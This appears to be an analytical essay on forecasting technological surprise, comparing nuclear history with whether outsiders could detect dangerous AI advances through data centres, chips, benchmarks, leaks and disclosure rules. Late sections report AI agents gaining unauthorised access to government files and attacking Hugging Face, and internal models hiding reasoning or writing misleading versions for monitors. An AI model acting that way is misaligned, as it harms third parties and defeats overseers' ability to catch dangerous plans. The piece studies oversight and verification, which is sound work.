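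In weapons policy a forecast can also provoke an arms race, as the fear of a German bomb did. According to Lehman, the supposed missile gap became a central issue in the 1960 presidential election and, together with further Soviet successes in space, shaped the new administration's decision to build up its nuclear forces. The American stockpile grew from 5,543 nuclear weapons in 1957 to 31,255 in 1967. Belief in the gap cannot explain all of this growth, because the stockpile kept growing long after satellites had shown that the Soviet Union was behind.

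Fear of provoking a rival can also lead a government to hold back. The National Academies, which advise the US government, give an example in their study of Army research, *Preventing Technology Surprise* (2026). The Germans tested a version of chaff, strips of metal that confuse radar, but stopped work in case the British found out and developed a countermeasure. The British later used chaff against them. Michael Handel, a theorist of surprise in war, concluded that it is safer to assume the enemy knows as much as you do and continue the work.

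His rule fits chaff well, because both sides understood it and it was cheap. The British had also hesitated, keeping their own chaff out of use for more than a year in case the Germans copied it. But under the same rule, the Americans in 1943 should have kept racing against a German bomb programme that hardly existed. The rule protects a country from falling behind, but if every country follows it, none can stop racing.

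Warnings can also lead to secrecy. Leo Szilard's helped stop physics journals from publishing research on fission, which deprived later forecasters of evidence they needed. And if a warning leads people to prevent the harm, it will look like a false alarm afterwards. Forecasters can reduce this confusion by stating what response they assume, as in "a weapon is likely within ten years if nobody negotiates a ban."

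### Two plans for being less surprised

The National Academies define surprise as a mismatch between what people expect and what they experience. They use four types of technological surprise that come from the warning office of the Defense Intelligence Agency, the Pentagon's intelligence service:

| Type | Example in the study |
|---|---|
| A major breakthrough in science or engineering | Stealth aircraft |
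| The revelation of another party's secret advances | The machine that helped Britain break the German Enigma cipher |
| Faster progress than anyone expected | British radar in 1940 |
| A new use of existing technology | German tank divisions in the invasion of France |

Unlike the Hoover Institution's categories, these types account for secrecy, but they overlap. Stealth aircraft, which the Americans developed in secret, would fit the second type just as well, and the atomic bomb fits the first three. The radar example is doubtful, since some German sets were more precise and much of Britain's advantage came from the control rooms that passed radar reports to its fighters.

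The National Academies say scholars now agree that technological surprise is unavoidable, though Handel thought in 1987 that good intelligence could prevent it. The Academies conclude that governments can reduce the risk but not remove it. They want the Army to keep its own scientists and fund long-term research, because private companies have little reason to develop products that only an army would buy. They found no evidence that the Army regularly added new scientific ideas to its models of future wars.

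They also say that reducing the effects of surprise takes exactly the same approach as preventing it, which seems wrong. Better scanning of foreign research might prevent a surprise but would do little to help a country recover, while spare equipment and rehearsed plans would help after any surprise, even one nobody could have foreseen.

Langan Riekhof and Lin recommend anticipating surprises by watching papers, patents and commercial activity, and by using red teams, in which experts play a rival and try to work out what it could build. They warn that red teams fail when the players don't know the rival's culture and act as they themselves would. American analysts made much the same mistake about India before its 1998 nuclear tests.

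On how to respond to a surprise, they quote the investor Warren Buffett: "Predicting rain doesn't count; building arks does." They want governments to write and rehearse response plans, choose trusted experts in advance and decide how to inform the public. Their clearest example is a quantum computer able to break today's encryption. A rival can store encrypted messages now and read them once it has such a machine, so agencies could already work out which secrets the machine would expose. A response plan would be useful whether the machine arrived in five years or twenty.

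They also propose a permanent devil's advocate to make policymakers take unlikely events seriously and plan for them. The Catholic Church long appointed an official to argue against candidates for sainthood, and American and Israeli intelligence services have had units that challenge the prevailing view. They also want reviewers to ask, after a surprise, why officials had no contingency plan as well as why analysts gave no warning. Otherwise, officials can blame their own inaction on the analysts.

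### Does preparation work?

Langan Riekhof and Lin offer little evidence that these measures reduce surprise. They cite Israel's contrarian units as a model, but also list the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023 among the great surprises. One failure doesn't show that such units are useless, because the attacks they help to prevent are hard to count. But nobody has compared many governments with and without a devil's advocate, and great surprises are too rare for such a comparison to prove much.

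Experiments provide some indirect evidence. In a 2001 study by the psychologist Charlan Nemeth and colleagues, groups thought more originally when one member really disagreed with them than when a member was only told to play devil's advocate. Between 2011 and 2015, an American intelligence research agency funded forecasting tournaments in which researchers randomly assigned volunteers to different conditions. A short training in probability made the volunteers more accurate, and so did working in teams. However, most of the questions concerned public events over the next year or so rather than secret research.

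Preparation clearly helped in a few historical cases. The Army's spare rocket let the United States answer Sputnik within four months. Lehman adds the Polaris submarine, which carried nuclear missiles. The Navy cut an attack submarine already under construction in two and added a section for missiles, which put Polaris on patrol in two years instead of at least seven. A supporter of preparation selected these successes, and they don't show how often governments pay for preparations they never use.

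The Air Force's filter flights are a better test, because the Air Force started them before anyone knew when they would be needed. They detected the first Soviet atomic test within days, even though the CIA had expected it to come years later.

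## Would a dangerous advance in AI be visible from outside the laboratories?

The Air Force could plan its filter flights because physicists knew what a nuclear explosion would leave in the air. Nobody knows of a comparable trace for a dangerous advance in AI, such as a system that can break into well-defended computer networks or do years of research without people. In his 2017 essay, Yudkowsky gave substantial weight to a scenario he summed up as "There's not much sign visible outside a Manhattan Project until Hiroshima". He favoured it because it is simple, while any more detailed story of how the world would find out depends on several things happening in a particular way.

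Aird replied in *Failures in technology forecasting* that the bomb was a doubtful comparison because its development had been secret and military from early on, while civilian companies led AI research and were, if anything, "worryingly open". That description was fair in 2020, when OpenAI published the size of its GPT-3 model and the sources of its training text. But in its 2023 report on GPT-4, OpenAI withheld the model's size, training data, hardware and methods. One reader had already objected to Aird that what matters is how open the research will be when the decisive advances come.

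Outsiders can now see even less of what AI laboratories are building. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) cites more than two dozen unnamed sources, who said that OpenAI and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones. Some people at the companies wanted to keep future models for internal use, and others wanted to stop training new ones. "Far more powerful" is vague, and readers can't judge how much anonymous sources know. But neither company disputes the claim in the statements Mills quotes. Outsiders therefore know that unreleased models exist, but not how far ahead they are.

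### What outsiders can see

The largest data centres are too big to hide. In September 2026 the research group Epoch AI ranked Colossus 2 first, at about 946 megawatts, in *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity* (2026). Companies also publish what they spend. Tom's Hardware reported in 2026 that Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned to invest about $725 billion that year. Not all of that is for AI or for sites in America, but it equals more than 2 per cent of American GDP. The Manhattan Project, which the war helped to hide, took 0.4 per cent in its most expensive year.

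Outsiders can see from spending how hard companies are trying, and they test the models to find out what the companies have achieved. Epoch's Capabilities Index combines many tests into one score, which was about 126 for GPT-4 in March 2023, 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 167 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. The best score began to rise faster in 2024 and has since risen by a fairly steady 14 to 15 points a year. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and examine, trail the best closed ones by about four months, so outsiders can soon study a model close to the best public systems even if a company refuses them access.

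But the index covers only models that outsiders can test, so it tracks when companies release models, not when they finish them. If a company kept a sudden advance secret, the index would not show it.

Staff at AI laboratories also speak publicly about the risks of their work, which division heads at Los Alamos could not do in 1944. In September 2026, the head of alignment at Anthropic, whose job is to make models behave as people intend, wrote on X that development was quickly becoming too fast to keep safe.

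### Where a data centre could hide

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) asks how small a data centre must be for outsiders to miss it. It measures size in H100-equivalents, named after an Nvidia chip that draws roughly a kilowatt, including its supporting equipment. Outsiders can recognise a data centre by its cooling equipment. A site with 10,000 of these chips needs cooling towers or large chillers, although the building may cover only about 2,000 square metres. Only 3 per cent of American commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower.

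One researcher's program for recognising data centres in satellite images found every site above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four smaller ones. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that their threshold of 10,000 chips depends on this single study, and that intelligence agencies may do better.

The table combines their descriptions with a rough calculation of how long a training run would take at each site. The calculation assumes that each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, about 40 per cent of its rated speed. Proposed treaties would ban training runs above limits ranging from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ operations.

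| H100-equivalents | Power | What shows from outside | Time for 10²⁵ operations | Time for 10²⁷ operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 MW | A 12-metre container with ordinary air-conditioning | 8 years | 800 years |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Chillers like those on a hospital or supermarket | 9 to 10 months | 80 years |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large chillers on a small building | 1 month | 8 years |
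| 100,000 | 100 MW | The same equipment on a much larger scale | 3 days | 9 to 10 months |

Outside estimates put GPT-4's training at about 2 × 10²⁵ operations. A data center just large enough for satellites to find reliably could perform that many in two months.

These odds apply to an owner who isn't trying to hide. If he is, Koopmanschap and Barten think nobody can rule out a secret site with 10,000 to 100,000 chips, though the larger size would be difficult. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) finds that an underwater site would be possible but awkward, mainly because large training runs need constant repairs by hand. A disused mine would be easier, and an ordinary industrial building easier still. Inspectors could look for such places, and *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) adds that firms supplying specialised parts could report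 unusual orders.

Another check is to count the chips. Epoch had traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them, but had located the buildings that house only 15 per cent. Koopmanschap and Barten expect researchers could trace many of the rest, leaving around a million unaccounted for. At a kilowatt each, a million chips would draw about as much power as Colossus 2. The missing chips are unlikely to all be in one place, but such a high upper limit on the size of a secret cluster is not very reassuring.

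A secret site with 100,000 chips is more plausible, but it would have about a tenth of Colossus 2's power. Its owner would be unlikely to overtake the leading companies through computing power alone and would need a better method, which satellite images would not show. Better methods also reduce the number of chips a given system requires, so progressively smaller sites will become worth looking for.

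The leading companies don't need secret buildings to hide a dangerous advance. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), satellites probably can't even distinguish AI data centres from other kinds. No photograph can show whether the chips in a known building are being used to answer customers' questions or to train a new model.

### From 0.5 to 62.7 per cent

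ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar, game-like puzzles that people can solve without instructions. When the ARC Prize Foundation released it in March 2026, the best AI model scored about 0.5 per cent. Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2 per cent on 24 July, and GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent on 3 September. Astra also reached 99.9 per cent that day using software features that OpenAI had designed to manage the model's working memory, but that score is not comparable with the others.

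In less than six months, the best models went from almost complete failure to solving most of the test. But the Capabilities Index rose by 17 points in the thirteen months between GPT-5 and Astra, which is close to its usual rate. A steady average can therefore hide a very rapid gain in one ability.

The gain looks more regular when expressed as odds, the ratio of points won to points missed. The odds were about 1 to 200 in March, 1 to 2.3 in late July and 1.7 to 1 in early September, so they roughly tripled every month in both intervals. Anyone who had extended that trend in July would have predicted a score of about 65 per cent for early September, very close to the actual result.

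The trend is less convincing than it looks, because it rests on three results from two companies, and it is easy to choose a scale afterwards that makes so few results line up. In March there was only one result, so there was no trend to extrapolate. People who design such tests also choose problems that current models fail, so a score near zero at release is weak evidence that success is far off. ARC-AGI-3 gave perhaps six weeks' notice to someone who plotted the results on the right scale, but it would have misled anyone who took 0.5 per cent to mean that the ability was remote.

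### Models that stay inside

In October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts written by a model that it had not released. Many came with proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check each step. Outsiders could therefore check much of the work, but they could not give the model a problem of their own or find out what else it could do. Mathematical results are also good advertising, and a company would have less reason to disclose that its model had learned to break into banks.

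Outsiders may learn of an advance in AI from a laboratory's own announcement. According to Yeniçağ's *Matematiğin 150 yıllık dev kilitlerinden birine yapay zekâ eli değdi*, Anthropic announced in August 2026 that an unreleased model had made partial progress on the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how the prime numbers are distributed. An employee had told the model to really try to solve the problem. The model worked alone for about a day and a half, split the task among 60 copies of itself and tried 650 ideas. It did not find a proof, but it established some new results.

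Three months later an Anthropic mathematician, Levent Alpöge, said he and Claude had found a complete proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Associated Press' *Anthropic worker claims to have solved a Holy Grail of math problems* (2026) reports that they found it late on a Sunday night in November and that he announced it on the Friday, a day after Anthropic's stock-market debut. The proof runs to 17 million lines of Lean. Eisenstadt and Metz's *Anthropic researcher claims AI helped solve 150-year-old Riemann hypothesis* quotes an MIT mathematician who had checked the code on his own computer and knew of at least three others who had done so. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a million dollars for a solution, still listed the problem as unsolved hours after the announcement, and its president said real understanding would take a long time.

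If the proof holds, the August announcement was a real warning sign, but nobody reading it could have told whether the rest would take three months or thirty years. The public also heard within a week largely because Alpöge was impatient. He wrote that he "just could not live" if he waited any longer.

Outsiders can see some signs of a dangerous advance only if developers disclose them. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that Claude "leads" 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development, up from under 1 per cent in February. This may be the most important number for a forecaster, because models that improve models might speed up all AI progress. Yet only Anthropic has the records needed to calculate it, and the company used its own models to make the ratings on which it is based.

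News of accidents can also be slow. The Australian government learned only in September 2026 that an OpenAI agent, a model that carries out tasks on computers by itself, had gained access to some government files in June. OpenAI's agents also attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, but OpenAI did not discover until 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out. Hugging Face noticed the attack because it was the target, but outsiders would have seen no sign of an equally dangerous system that stayed on its developer's computers.

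A dangerous advance in AI could surprise even the people who trained the model. Developers have relied on models writing out their reasoning, which lets monitors catch dangerous plans. Mills's sources said that the most advanced internal models sometimes hid their reasoning or wrote a misleading version for the monitors.

### Do secrets leak within two years?

Ord thinks that even a group as secure as Los Alamos would lose its key ideas to rivals within roughly two months to two years. This range matches two leaks in his history of the bomb. The MAUD Committee's findings reached Moscow after about two months, and news of plutonium reached it after about two years. Ord infers that a developer could not plan to build powerful AI first and make it safe afterwards, because rivals would be too close behind to leave time for that.

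He concedes that only the Soviet Union spied so successfully, possibly for reasons that will not recur. The range also leaves out secrets that never leaked, since they have no leak date. These leaks went to one government's spies, and American newspaper readers learned nothing from them, so fast leaks between rivals do not guarantee a warning for the public.

The history of reasoning models gives Ord some support. In November 2023 Reuters reported that researchers had warned OpenAI's board about a discovery called Q*. Journalists later connected it with o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering, which OpenAI released in September 2024 without fully explaining how it worked. In January 2025 DeepSeek released its own reasoning model, R1, and published a method for building such models. If the connection is right, outsiders knew the name of the discovery ten months before OpenAI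 released o1, and had a published method fourteen months after the first report. But DeepSeek seems to have worked out the method largely for itself, so the case is better evidence that rivals catch up quickly than that secrets leak.

The Decoder's *Anthropic leak reveals new model "Claude Mythos"* (2026) describes a leak in March 2026, when a wrong setting in the software behind Anthropic's website left nearly 3,000 internal documents open to anyone. They included drafts announcing that the company had finished training a model called Claude Mythos, which the drafts described as far ahead of any other in cyber capabilities. The drafts disclosed that the model existed and roughly what it could do, but not how to build it. That information is useful to a forecaster, though a rival would have preferred the method. Anthropic was already testing the model with customers and drafting its announcement,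 so the leak probably brought the news forward by only a few weeks.

Ord's estimate concerns ideas, but building the bomb took more than ideas. The Soviet Union had a detailed design by 1945 but needed four more years to build the factories and test a weapon. With AI, that delay could be much shorter, because a thief who copied a model's weights, the numbers produced by training, would have the finished system and need only enough chips to run it.

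### If a government took over

A state-run project would come closest to the scenario that Yudkowsky described. In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to develop artificial general intelligence, or systems that match people at most intellectual work. Wellerstein pointed out a decade earlier that public calls for a "new Manhattan Project" are self-contradictory, because nobody called publicly for the first one. Insiders lobbied for it in private, and security officers would have silenced anyone who proposed it openly.

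A secret government AI project could remove several warning signs at once. A government would not have to publish accounts for shareholders or release products, and it could imprison staff who talked. The big secret military programmes compared earlier stayed hidden for seven to sixteen years.

A secret AI project would still need chips. Koopmanschap and Barten note that one company, TSMC in Taiwan, makes almost all of the most advanced ones, that three firms make the fast memory they require, and that a single Dutch firm, ASML, makes the most advanced machines for printing them. A government could hardly order a million chips without people at these companies noticing, but it could take over existing data centres instead. The remaining signs would then resemble the ones Georgy Flerov noticed in the physics journals. Well-known researchers would go quiet, and companies that had released a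 new model every few months would stop.

Even a halt in releases would be an ambiguous sign, because private companies are already considering one for other reasons. If Anthropic or OpenAI released nothing for a year, outsiders could suspect a secret government contract, a model too dangerous to sell, or a run of failures. Flerov had fewer explanations to consider when he noticed that physicists had stopped publishing on fission.

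### How far behind would outsiders be?

There are strong reasons to expect some warning, if warning means knowing roughly how capable AI systems are. Building these systems takes enormous and visible resources. Companies have reason to publicize them because they want customers, investors and fame, and several companies are close enough in capability that one may soon reveal what another keeps secret. The public heard about Mythos, and about the model behind the 722 manuscripts, before it could use either. American newspaper readers in 1945 had less information about the atomic bomb before Hiroshima.

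How useful this is depends on how far internal models are ahead of public ones. If the gap is six months, then at 15 index points a year the best internal models would be 7 or 8 points ahead, less than half the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-6 Astra. Outsiders would be slightly out of date. But if AI systems took over much of the research and progress inside the laboratories became four times as fast, a six-month gap would amount to 30 points, nearly twice that difference.

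Nobody outside the laboratories knows whether this will happen. Anthropic's staff reported that an early version of Mythos made them four times as productive on average, but they may not make four times the progress, since experiments still take chips and time. A gradual acceleration would probably show up in faster releases. The worst case for outsiders is that companies stop releasing their best models just as progress speeds up. Some of Mills's sources were debating whether to withhold models in this way for safety reasons. That may well be the right choice for a dangerous model, but the public would lose its best measure of progress when it most needed one.

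AI companies have in effect already given a general warning by saying that very powerful systems may be close. Outsiders seem unlikely to be warned that a particular dangerous ability will appear in a particular month unless the developers tell them.

The law so far requires AI companies to disclose little about how they use their models internally. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) acknowledged a significant information gap about this use. California's SB 53 has since required developers to assess catastrophic risks from internal use and submit summaries every quarter, and a European Union code asks for a description of how each model has been used. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, observe that neither specifies what developers should disclose about these uses or make public. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI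 Regulation* (2026) points out that the rules also do not clearly separate "research", which is exempt, from "deployment", which is not. A company could therefore use a model every day for its own work and classify that use as research.

Charnock and colleagues propose that developers report how much more capable their internal models are than public ones in areas such as hacking, how long the internal models work without human direction, and what share of internal computing they use. These figures would help forecasters estimate the gap. They admit that publishing the figures could also prompt rivals to speed up research, so they would give the sensitive details to regulators or trusted auditors and publish only summaries.

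One proposal is to produce new test scores after every major internal update or every 90 days, whichever is sooner. The first condition matters more because a model can improve a lot in 90 days. At the pace of the ARC-AGI-3 results, its odds of success would rise nearly thirtyfold in that time, taking a score of 3 per cent to about 45 per cent.
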